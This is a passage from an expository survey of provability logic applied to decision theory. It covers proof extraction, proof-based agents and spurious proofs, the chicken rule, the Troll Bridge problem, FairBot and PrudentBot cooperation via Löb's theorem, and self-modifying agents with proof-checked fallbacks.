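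The claim that each pass lowers the rank is Π1 when the rank and the order are computable, so a proof of it in any consistent theory can be trusted. The claim that the order is well-founded needs a separate justification. This is hardly in doubt for whole numbers and pairs of them. Harder termination proofs use longer orders, up to one called ε₀, which Gentzen used in 1936 to prove PA consistent. PA can justify induction along each shorter order in the usual series but not along ε₀ itself. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described a simple number process, now called a Goodstein sequence, and used ε₀ to prove that it always ends. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

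### Extracting a bound from a proof

Some termination proofs also give a bound on the number of steps. In Andréka and colleagues' version, the countdown program tests whether x is 0, subtracts 1 if it isn't, and jumps back to the test. From x = 0 it reaches its halt command in 1 step. If it takes s steps from x, it takes s + 3 from x + 1, because the extra pass adds a test, a subtraction and a jump. This proves by induction that the program always halts, and it also shows that the program takes 3x + 1 steps. We can therefore replace "the program eventually halts" with the Π1 claim "the program halts within 3x + 1 steps".

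Georg Kreisel showed in the early 1950s how to extract a program from any PA proof that for every x there is a y with a checkable property. The program computes such a y from x, but it may need recursion along one of the orders below ε₀. Charles Parsons showed around 1970 that the program can be primitive recursive if the proof uses induction only for Σ1 formulas.

Applying the method to the controller exposes the false axiom. The proof in PA + ¬Con(PA) that the controller shuts down becomes a proof in PA that the controller shuts down if some n codes a contradiction in PA. One can extract from this proof a function b(n) that converts the code of a contradiction into a shutdown time. Getting an actual deadline would therefore require a contradiction in PA. Adding a Π1 axiom, such as Con(PA), does not cause this problem, because it does not assert that any number exists.

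Extraction still relies on the extracted program giving a value for every input. This is clear for 3x + 1. For a program that uses a longer order, it depends on that order being well-founded, as with ranking functions. PA can prove that the program extracted from any one PA proof always gives a value, but a guarantee that covers every PA proof at once requires ε₀ to be well-founded. The bounds can also grow far faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. The program then does stop, but the bound is too long for anyone to wait out.

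## Agents that choose actions by searching for proofs (2010 to 2012, and the Troll Bridge problem)

Between 2010 and 2012, contributors to the forum LessWrong designed agents that prove theorems about their own behaviour and act on the results. They wanted to explain how a deterministic program can choose anything. Such a program has only one possible output, so asking what would happen if it did something else means asking about a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein call these hypotheticals counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

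An early design appears in Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). It has two programs. The universe program calls the agent program and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent can read the source code of both. Write A for the action the agent returns and U for the resulting utility. The agent looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, of sentences of the form

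A = a → U = u,

or "if I do a, I get u". It then takes the action with the largest u it has found.

Slepnev tried the design on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The universe program runs the agent once to make the prediction and again to get the choice. The program's source code is enough for short proofs that taking only the second box gives $1,000,000 and that taking both gives $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that such an agent controls a program with no inputs and an already fixed output.

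The agent needs proofs because the truth of these sentences is not enough to guide its choice. In logic, an implication with a false first half is true. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a bad adviser tells the agent that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5. The agent therefore takes action 2. Both pieces of advice are then true as implications, the first because the agent did not take action 1 and the second because action 2 does yield 5.

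### Spurious proofs and the choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Proofs have a similar weakness. If PA proves A ≠ a, it also proves A = a → U = u for every u. An agent that can prove it will not do something can therefore prove anything about the consequences of doing it.

Consider an agent that may take $5 or $10 and receives the amount it takes. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one that searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Let φ be the sentence

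(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

If the search has no length limit, the following argument works inside PA:

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $5.
3. So A = 5 and U = 5, and the first half of φ is true.
4. A = 10 is false, so the second half is true as well.
5. Therefore, if PA proves φ, then φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, but φ is true only because the agent acts on the proof. More thinking would not help, and neither would experience, because the agent never takes the $10 to see what happens.

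Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose a whole policy by considering what follows if its algorithm adopts that policy. In Slepnev's example, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes the action that the proof shows to be best if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose badly by giving it a proof that passes the check.

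Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in a simple universe, where the honest proofs are very short. But *Embedded Agency* notes that someone could replace the universe program with an equivalent one that is harder to predict. The honest proofs would then get longer, while the spurious ones would stay about as short.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) analyses an agent that tries the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves every utility for that action, so the agent keeps whichever it tried first. Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. If PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent values the $10 at 0 and the $5 at 5, and takes the $5. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10. Now suppose the agent tries 0 first for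 both and breaks ties in favour of the $10. By the same argument, PA proves A ≠ 5, and the agent takes the $10. Its valuation of the $5 at 0 is just as spurious, but it doesn't lead to a worse choice.

Benson-Tilsen proved that a search order guarantees the best available result for all payoffs if and only if it tries the highest conceivable utility first for every action. If PA proved that an agent using this order would not take some action, the agent would assign that action the top utility and take it, making PA's theorem false. Slepnev's 2010 agent had this protection up to its length limit, because it kept the largest utility it found rather than the first.

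### The rule against predicting oneself

Nesov proposed making the protection an explicit rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an agent with no limit on its proof search:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, do a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a some u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
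3. Do the action with the highest u.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and people now call it the chicken rule. The agent can follow these steps only with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. No ordinary program can do this for every sentence.

The rule is never triggered. If PA proved that the agent would not take some available action, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA's theorems are true, PA never proves A ≠ a for any available action a. PA therefore cannot prove two different utilities for the same action, because together they would imply A ≠ a. In the choice between $5 and $10, PA proves the correct payoffs from the universe's source code and no others, so the agent takes the $10.

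It also follows that PA together with A = a is consistent for every available action a. By the completeness theorem, the agent therefore takes each action in some model of PA. It takes its actual action in the standard model and the other actions only in nonstandard models.

### Nisan's lemma

Slepnev at first wrote that breaking the rule's guarantee would make the agent's theory inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" when a reader objected. How much the guarantee needs depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions, as Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, worked out for an agent that can cooperate or defect. The same lemma applies to the $5 and the $10. Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves A ≠ 5, and if so takes the $5. If not, it checks whether PA proves A ≠ 10, and if so takes the $10. If both checks fail, it compares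 the payoffs. PA proves each of the following:

1. □(A ≠ 5) → ¬Con(PA). If PA proves A ≠ 5, the agent takes the $5. PA can confirm this from the proof, so it also proves A = 5.
2. ¬Con(PA) → A = 5. If PA is inconsistent it proves everything, including A ≠ 5, so the first check succeeds.
3. □(A ≠ 10) → ¬Con(PA + Con(PA)). Suppose PA proves A ≠ 10. By line 1, PA + Con(PA) proves that the first check fails. It also proves that the second succeeds, and hence that A = 10, which is a contradiction.
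4. Con(PA) ∧ ¬Con(PA + Con(PA)) → A = 10. If PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, PA proves ¬Con(PA), and so by line 2 it proves A = 5. If PA is nevertheless consistent, the first check fails by line 1 and the second succeeds.

So the consistency of PA is enough to show that PA cannot rule out the $5. For the $10, Nisan has to assume that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. This assumption holds because PA is Σ1-sound.

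PA + ¬Con(PA) lacks this property. Suppose the agent uses it instead of PA throughout. The theory proves its own inconsistency, so by line 2 it proves that the agent takes the $5. But the theory is consistent, so it does not prove A ≠ 5, and the first check fails. The second check succeeds, because the theory proves A = 5 and therefore A ≠ 10. So the chicken rule fires and the agent takes the $10, contrary to what the theory proved. The agent does not compare the payoffs, so it would take the $10 even if the $5 option paid a million dollars.

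### Where the other actions happen

For the agent that uses PA, the lemma also identifies the models in which it takes the $5. If neither check succeeds, the agent compares the payoffs and takes the $10. It therefore takes the $5 only if the first check succeeds, which by line 1 requires PA to be inconsistent. Line 2 gives the converse, so PA proves

A = 5 ↔ ¬Con(PA).

This agent takes the $5, and receives it, in exactly the models of PA + ¬Con(PA), where it "finds" a nonstandard proof of A ≠ 5. The theorem "if I take the $5, I get $5" also holds in the standard model, but only vacuously, because the agent does not take the $5 there.

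The models in which the agent takes the $5 depend on the order in which its program checks the actions. If it checks the $10 first, it takes the $5 in exactly those models where PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not. It still gets $5 in every such model, because that payoff follows from the source code of the universe.

None of this applies to a program that halts. If it returns 10, PA proves A = 10, so it returns 10 in every model of PA. Nisan first described part of the construction as computable but corrected this after a reader's comment, because PA would prove what a computable agent does.

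Slepnev's agent of 2010 halts, so PA proves both A ≠ a and A = a → U = 1,000,000,000 for every action a that the agent does not take. The agent fails to find these proofs only because they exceed its limit on proof length. If there were a short enough proof of A ≠ a, the agent would also find proofs that a leads to enormous utilities, and it would take a. Slepnev later disliked this solution because the length limit is an arbitrary constant that the universe program does not determine. In the slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev describes agents with a provability oracle as equivalent to sentences of PA, and agents with a limit on proof size as only "almost" equivalent.

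### The Troll Bridge argument

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a case where this kind of reasoning seems to go wrong. An agent can cross a bridge or stay away, which has utility 0. Crossing has utility 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has the same structure without the troll. Eisenstat's agent is the simpler one to follow. Adapted to the bridge, it crosses if PA proves "if I cross, U = 10", and otherwise stays away. Write C for "the agent crosses". The argument runs inside PA:

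1. Suppose C.
2. Suppose also that PA proves C → U = −10.
3. Since the agent crosses, its code implies that PA proves C → U = 10.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves ¬C, because U cannot have both values.
5. From line 3, PA also proves C, because it can confirm that the agent's search succeeds.
6. So PA is inconsistent.
7. So the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
8. Dropping the two assumptions in turn, if PA proves C → U = −10, then C → U = −10.
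9. By Löb's theorem, C → U = −10.

PA thus proves that crossing leads to disaster. It does not also prove C → U = 10, since the agent would then cross and lines 4 and 5 would make PA inconsistent. The agent therefore stays away. (Demski's own agent compares the provable utilities of both actions, which adds a case at line 3.)

PA proves C ↔ ¬Con(PA). If the agent crosses, then by line 9 it gets −10, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that crossing is worth 10, so the agent crosses. The models in which the agent crosses are again exactly the models of PA + ¬Con(PA), and in all of them the bridge explodes. In the standard model PA is consistent, so anyone who crossed would be safe.

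Demski considers the decision not to cross reasonable, because a proof-based agent cannot prove its own theory consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski's objection is that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Eisenstat calls the reasoning "causally backwards". The search for a proof causes the agent to cross, but the argument starts from the crossing, infers that the search succeeded, and then infers that PA is inconsistent. This is logically valid, but when we ask what would happen if someone acted differently, we normally hold the causes of the action fixed and change only its effects. In a causal diagram, we do this by cutting the arrows leading into the action. According to Eisenstat, nobody had a good counterpart to this operation for logical facts.

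Limiting the length of the proofs the agent searches doesn't remove the problem. Such an agent halts, so it crosses in no model of PA, and PA proves both that crossing would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. But Eisenstat shows that the proof of harm is short, its length growing only with the logarithm of the limit, while every proof of benefit is longer than the limit. This refutes a conjecture by Garrabrant that, roughly, the consequence with the much shorter proof is the genuine one.

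### Agents that weigh risks

One might expect an agent that uses probabilities to do better, since it could cross if an explosion seemed unlikely. Demski's probabilistic agent assigns probability 0 to anything PA refutes. A version of the chicken rule makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and breaks ties by staying away. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

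Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Since it expected −10 from crossing, it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the bridge explodes. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10, and by Löb's theorem, as before, PA proves outright that crossing gives −10. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10, because it is certain of the explosion and never weighs the two outcomes. This version seems to me more damaging, because the decision itself is now wrong.

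Random exploration also fails if the troll punishes crossings made at random. Logical induction is a method of learning probabilities for mathematical statements. Demski reports, without proof, that an agent using it may cross safely for a long time and then stop for good when it finds the Löbian proof. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning will cross and keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge.

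### Are nonstandard models a good guide to "what if"?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One restated its reasoning this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own consistency and am therefore inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Demski agreed that this is not obviously mad, but compared it to a chess player who assumes that only a lunatic would make a certain move, and that a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly. The player rejects the move without examining it. An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but the agent is in a different position because it is still deciding whether to step.

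Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in the comments, that the argument depends on what the agent does by default when its search fails. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to suit the agent, and that sensible behaviour should not depend on such a detail anyway.

The case for using nonstandard models is that they give every available action a consistent set of consequences, even though the agent and the universe are deterministic. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post welcomed the chicken rule for this reason, as a way to build "counterfactual worlds" from any theory that is true of the actual world. The same commenter soon thought less of the rule. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the theory cannot analyse could give a similar result, but this requires finding every place where the universe depends on the agent, which is most of the original problem.

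*Embedded Agency* explains why making an action possible is not enough. Its example is a robot that always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When the robot considers going right, it imagines being broken, expects terrible consequences and goes left. Similarly, an agent that uses the chicken rule to choose between $5 and $10 takes the $5 only in models where PA has a "proof" of 0=1. This does no harm in that problem because the payoff doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent.

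Benson-Tilsen's theorem assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of every action, so nonstandard models cannot give the wrong one. This assumption fails in the Troll Bridge problem. The true payoff of crossing is 10, but PA cannot prove this without proving Con(PA), and Con(PA) is false in every model where the agent crosses. I would therefore trust nonstandard models for payoffs that PA can derive from the action alone, but not for payoffs that depend on what PA can prove.

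The chicken rule has drawbacks even when it gives the right answer. Benson-Tilsen observes that the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. A later post, *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time, so that a brain scan reveals its choice. The scan is not a proof in PA, so it does not trigger the rule as Slepnev wrote it.

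Demski leaves a dilemma: agents that follow the chicken rule refuse to cross the bridge, but agents without some form of it act on spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard, so that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it. Giving the agent a stronger theory helps with only one version of the bridge at a time. An agent that uses PA + Con(PA) can prove that the original bridge is safe, and it crosses. But if the troll watches for an inconsistency in PA + Con(PA) instead, the same nine-line proof works for that theory, and the agent doesn't cross.

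## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will (2012 to 2014)

The agents in the last section proved theorems about a universe program. With a second reasoner, what each program does can depend on what it proves about the other. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this section, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose.

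One early solution is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of recursion theory, so their two versions would not cooperate with each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that both try this simulate each other forever.

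Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, because if neither cooperates then neither finds a proof. But Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft of 2012 that they cooperate. Write A for "the first cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first":

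1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, from the two source codes.
2. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Each program therefore finds the proof it needs. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being alike, so it also works if they are written in different languages. Because PA's theorems are true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

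FairBot needs an oracle, as Slepnev's 2011 agent did, but versions that limit the length of the proofs always halt.

### A logic of provability

Barasz and colleagues worked out what such programs do with a logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters that stand for sentences, the ordinary connectives and □. Besides the rules of ordinary propositional logic, GL has a rule that allows a step from a theorem φ to □φ, and two axioms:

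□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

The second axiom is Löb's theorem written as a formula. If we read □ as "PA proves" and replace the letters with any sentences of arithmetic, every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA. GL leaves out everything about arithmetic except provability, so it is far simpler than PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that a program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL.

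Models of GL consist of worlds, and □φ holds in a world if φ holds in every world accessible from it. For formulas without sentence letters, a single chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, … is enough, where the worlds accessible from world n are those numbered below n. The symbol ⊥ stands for 0=1, which is false in every world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □φ holds there for every φ, including ⊥. PA is therefore inconsistent in world 0, and every sentence counts as provable there, although not every sentence is true. In world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails in world 0, so PA is consistent. But □□⊥ holds in world 1, so PA also proves its own inconsistency there. In general, □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which is ⊥ with n + 1 boxes in front of it, holds in worlds 0 to n and fails in all higher ones.

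The chain also works for sentences that refer to their own provability. One example is Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. In world 0 everything counts as provable, so □G holds and G is false. In every higher world, □G fails because G is false in world 0, so G is true. Con(PA) is also false only in world 0, and PA proves that it is equivalent to G. We can always work out the truth values from world 0 upward in this way if the self-reference occurs inside a □, because the value of □φ depends only on lower worlds. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 that every definition of this kind has exactly one solution in GL, and that a formula without self-reference expresses it.

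Each row of values eventually stops changing, because □φ holds in every world if φ does, and if φ fails in some world, □φ fails in every world above it. The value the row settles on is also the value in reality, because PA proves a sentence of this kind exactly when it holds in every world of the chain. Reality thus behaves like one more world above all the numbered ones. Visser (1981), in *Aspects of Diagonalization & Provability*, adds such a world to the models and proves that its values always match the ones the others settle on.

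### The worlds as nonstandard models

So far, the worlds have only been a device for calculation. Henk's *Kripke Models Built from Models of Arithmetic* shows that models of PA can replace them. This requires a relation between models such that □φ holds in a model M exactly when φ holds in every model related to M.

Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* explains why one candidate relation between models fails. This relation links M to every model of PA that formulas can define inside M. Every model defines itself, so □φ would have to imply φ in every model. But in some models □G holds and G is false.

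Henk therefore also requires M to have a formula that defines truth for the inner model, and this formula must hold for everything that satisfies the definition of an axiom of PA in M. If M is nonstandard, this includes axioms of nonstandard length, because the induction template yields an axiom for every "formula" in M.

Suppose □φ holds in M, perhaps only because of a nonstandard proof. The proof's axioms are true in the inner model, and each step preserves truth. Since M satisfies induction, φ is also true in the inner model. Conversely, suppose □φ fails in M. Then "PA + ¬φ is consistent" holds in M, and carrying out the proof of Gödel's completeness theorem inside M produces an inner model in which φ is false.

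A model of PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore has no related models, since ⊥ would have to be true in them. The models of PA + ¬Con(PA) make up world 0, and the models of PA in which □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds and □ⁿ⊥ fails make up world n. All of these models are nonstandard, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is false in the standard model. Henk's theorem is more general and covers every finite model of GL, including those that branch.

### What FairBot does in each world

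DefectBot is a program that always defects. The table shows the actions of FairBot and DefectBot, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Program and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot with FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot with DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |

In world 0, FairBot cooperates with everyone, because everything counts as provable there. In world 1, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it in world 0, and in world 2 if its opponent does so in worlds 0 and 1. FairBot therefore cooperates with another FairBot in every world, but with DefectBot only in world 0.

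The table also shows what different theories can prove about these programs:

- PA proves that a program cooperates if its row has a C in every world.
- PA + Con(PA) proves it if the row has a C in every world from 1 upwards.
- PA + ¬Con(PA) proves it if the row has a C in world 0.

The same holds for defection, with D in place of C. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, even though DefectBot always defects. FairBot defects exactly when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot doesn't cooperate, so a proof that it does would make PA inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is thus equivalent to Con(PA), as "the agent stays away" was in the Troll Bridge problem. In the models of world 0, FairBot "finds" a nonstandard proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so cooperates.

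### PrudentBot's second check

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that many things behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return, and give the facetious example of a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker.

A program that defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot has to check how its opponent acts towards another program. Suppose a program bases its decision only on what PA can prove about its opponent's action towards it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with it in every world, as CooperateBot does, so the program must treat the two alike.

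PrudentBot therefore makes two checks. It cooperates with an opponent if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second check has to use a stronger theory than PA because FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot in world 0. PA cannot rule that world out, so it cannot prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. Con(PA) fails only in world 0, so adding it as an axiom removes exactly the models in which FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot. The table compares PrudentBot with two variants, one that uses PA for both checks and one that uses PA + Con(PA) for both.

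| Program and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot with DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot with PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PA-only variant with DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PA-only variant with itself | C | D | D | D | D |
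| PA + Con(PA) variant with DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PA + Con(PA) variant with itself | C | C | D | D | D |

The PA-only variant and its copy defect against each other. The variant's second check requires a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy actually does defect against DefectBot, but it cooperates with DefectBot in world 0, so PA cannot prove that it defects, and the check fails. The variant and FairBot also defect against each other for the same reason.

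Strengthening both checks doesn't help. The variant that uses PA + Con(PA) for both checks cooperates with DefectBot in world 1 as well, because PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent there and so proves everything. A check that ignores only world 0 still covers world 1, where this unwanted cooperation occurs. Barasz and colleagues therefore require the second check to use a stronger theory than the first. They add that a much stronger theory would be even better, because PrudentBot could then cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

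The stronger theories form a series. PA+1 is PA + Con(PA), PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+K excludes worlds 0 to K − 1. No K is enough for every opponent, as another program, WaitFairBot, shows. WaitFairBot with parameter K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. Since PA+K is consistent, the first condition makes no difference in reality, but it makes WaitFairBot defect in worlds 0 to K.

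If K is large enough, WaitFairBot ends in mutual defection with any program that defects against DefectBot and bases its decisions only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards some fixed simpler programs of the same kind. In worlds 0 to K, such a program treats WaitFairBot exactly as it treats DefectBot, and it has settled on defection by world K. WaitFairBot's search in world K + 1 covers world K, where the program defects, so the search fails and WaitFairBot defects too. The same happens in each higher world, and both programs defect in reality.

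### FairBot with a false axiom

FairBot′ is a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in T = PA + ¬Con(PA) instead of PA. When it plays DefectBot, it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, because T is consistent and proves that DefectBot defects. So FairBot′ defects. But T also proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot′". So T proves the false statement that FairBot′ cooperates with DefectBot.

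FairBot′ has the same row against DefectBot as the original FairBot, with a C in world 0 and a D everywhere else. The difference is that all models of T are in world 0, so T proves whatever holds in that column.

Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBot′, despite its false axiom, still cooperates with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA), although the two programs' theories contradict each other. Both theories contain PA, and the Löb argument for mutual cooperation works in PA alone, so each program finds the proof it needs.

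Other opponents can take advantage of FairBot′. One is the PA-only variant of PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot′ in world 0 and defects in all the others. T proves whatever holds in world 0, so it proves that the variant cooperates, and FairBot′ cooperates in response. The variant actually defects, but only because it cannot prove that FairBot′ defects against DefectBot, not because it was designed to exploit FairBot′. An opponent that always halts could not mislead FairBot′ this way, because PA proves what a halting program does and T is consistent.

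If PrudentBot is built on T, its second check, the guard, excludes no opponent. The guard would look for a proof in T + Con(T) that the opponent defects against DefectBot. T proves ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is inconsistent and proves this about every opponent. The program therefore behaves like FairBot′ and cooperates with CooperateBot. For PA, the guard removes world 0 and leaves the higher worlds, but T has no higher worlds.

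### Which theories obey GL

Everything that GL proves about □ is true of provability in PA. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL also proves every general law about provability in PA that PA itself can prove. If a formula is not a theorem of GL, its letters can be replaced with arithmetical sentences so that PA does not prove the result.

Solovay's proof starts with a finite model of GL in which the formula fails, and adds a starting world from which all the others are accessible. A function h begins in the starting world. At each step it checks one number, and moves to an accessible world j if that number codes a proof in PA that h does not end up in j. The definition of h refers to h itself, which Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences allows. If h ended up in some world j other than the start, PA would have proved a falsehood, so h never moves. But PA cannot prove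 this, and for each world in the original model there is a nonstandard model of PA in which h moves at nonstandard steps and ends up in that world. Henk uses the sentences "h ends up in j" to match worlds with models of PA.

The argument that h never moves assumes that PA does not prove certain falsehoods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Solovay's theorem holds for any Σ1-sound theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. The Σ1-soundness condition excludes PA + ¬Con(PA).

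Visser found what happens without that assumption. Let T be any theory that extends PA and whose axioms a program can list, and let □ now mean provability in T. The height of T is the smallest n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, and it is infinite if there is no such n. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) states the result this way:

- If the height of T is infinite, its provability logic is GL.
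- If the height of T is n, its provability logic is GL with □ⁿ⊥ as an extra axiom.

A theory of height n has only worlds 0 to n − 1. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves □⊥ but not ⊥, so it has height 1 and its logic is GL + □⊥. This logic has only world 0 and proves □φ for every φ. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent gives a theory of height 2, which has worlds 0 and 1.

Every Σ1-sound theory has infinite height, because each □ⁿ⊥ is a false Σ1 sentence. Visser's condition for GL is weaker than Σ1-soundness, since some theories that prove false Σ1 sentences also have infinite height. One is PA + ¬Con(ZF), which adds to PA the false axiom that the set theory ZF is inconsistent. If this theory proved □ⁿ⊥ for some n, then ZF + ¬Con(ZF) would prove it too. ZF also proves that if ¬Con(ZF) is true, then so is every theorem of PA + ¬Con(ZF). ZF + ¬Con(ZF) would therefore prove □ⁿ⁻¹⊥,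 then □ⁿ⁻²⊥, and so on down to ⊥. But if ZF + ¬Con(ZF) were inconsistent, ZF would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report computer-checked proofs of Gödel's second theorem and Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean. They also prove that a Σ1-sound theory T does not prove ¬Con(T). Another condition they use refers only to provability, and requires that T prove φ whenever it proves □φ. PA + ¬Con(PA) violates this condition when φ is ⊥.

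A FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(ZF) would be harder to recognise as faulty than FairBot′, because its theory obeys the same provability logic as PA and does not prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. But suppose its opponent cooperates if ZF proves 0=1 and otherwise defects. The theory proves that this opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects.

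## Self-modifying agents and the procrastination paradox (2012 to 2015)

Like FairBot, an agent that can rewrite its own code has to reason about another program, in this case one it is about to create. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description by Abram Demski, calls the original agent the predecessor and the modified agent the successor. A set of properties "tiles" if a predecessor and successor that both have those properties will never modify themselves in a way that changes the properties. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares gave the simplest model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, written in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

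### An agent with a fallback

The agent in this model makes one observation o and chooses one action a. Replacing its own program counts as an action, just like moving a robot arm. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of each action. The agent never computes EU, but it has a definition of EU in the language of set theory that it can use in proofs.

A fallback policy, fb, supplies a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, may be clever but nobody has to trust it. It proposes an action a together with a proof, in some theory T such as ZFC, of the target theorem

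EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).

The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default action. If the theorems of T are true, the agent never does worse than the default, however bad the suggester is. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it proves that doing so is worthwhile.

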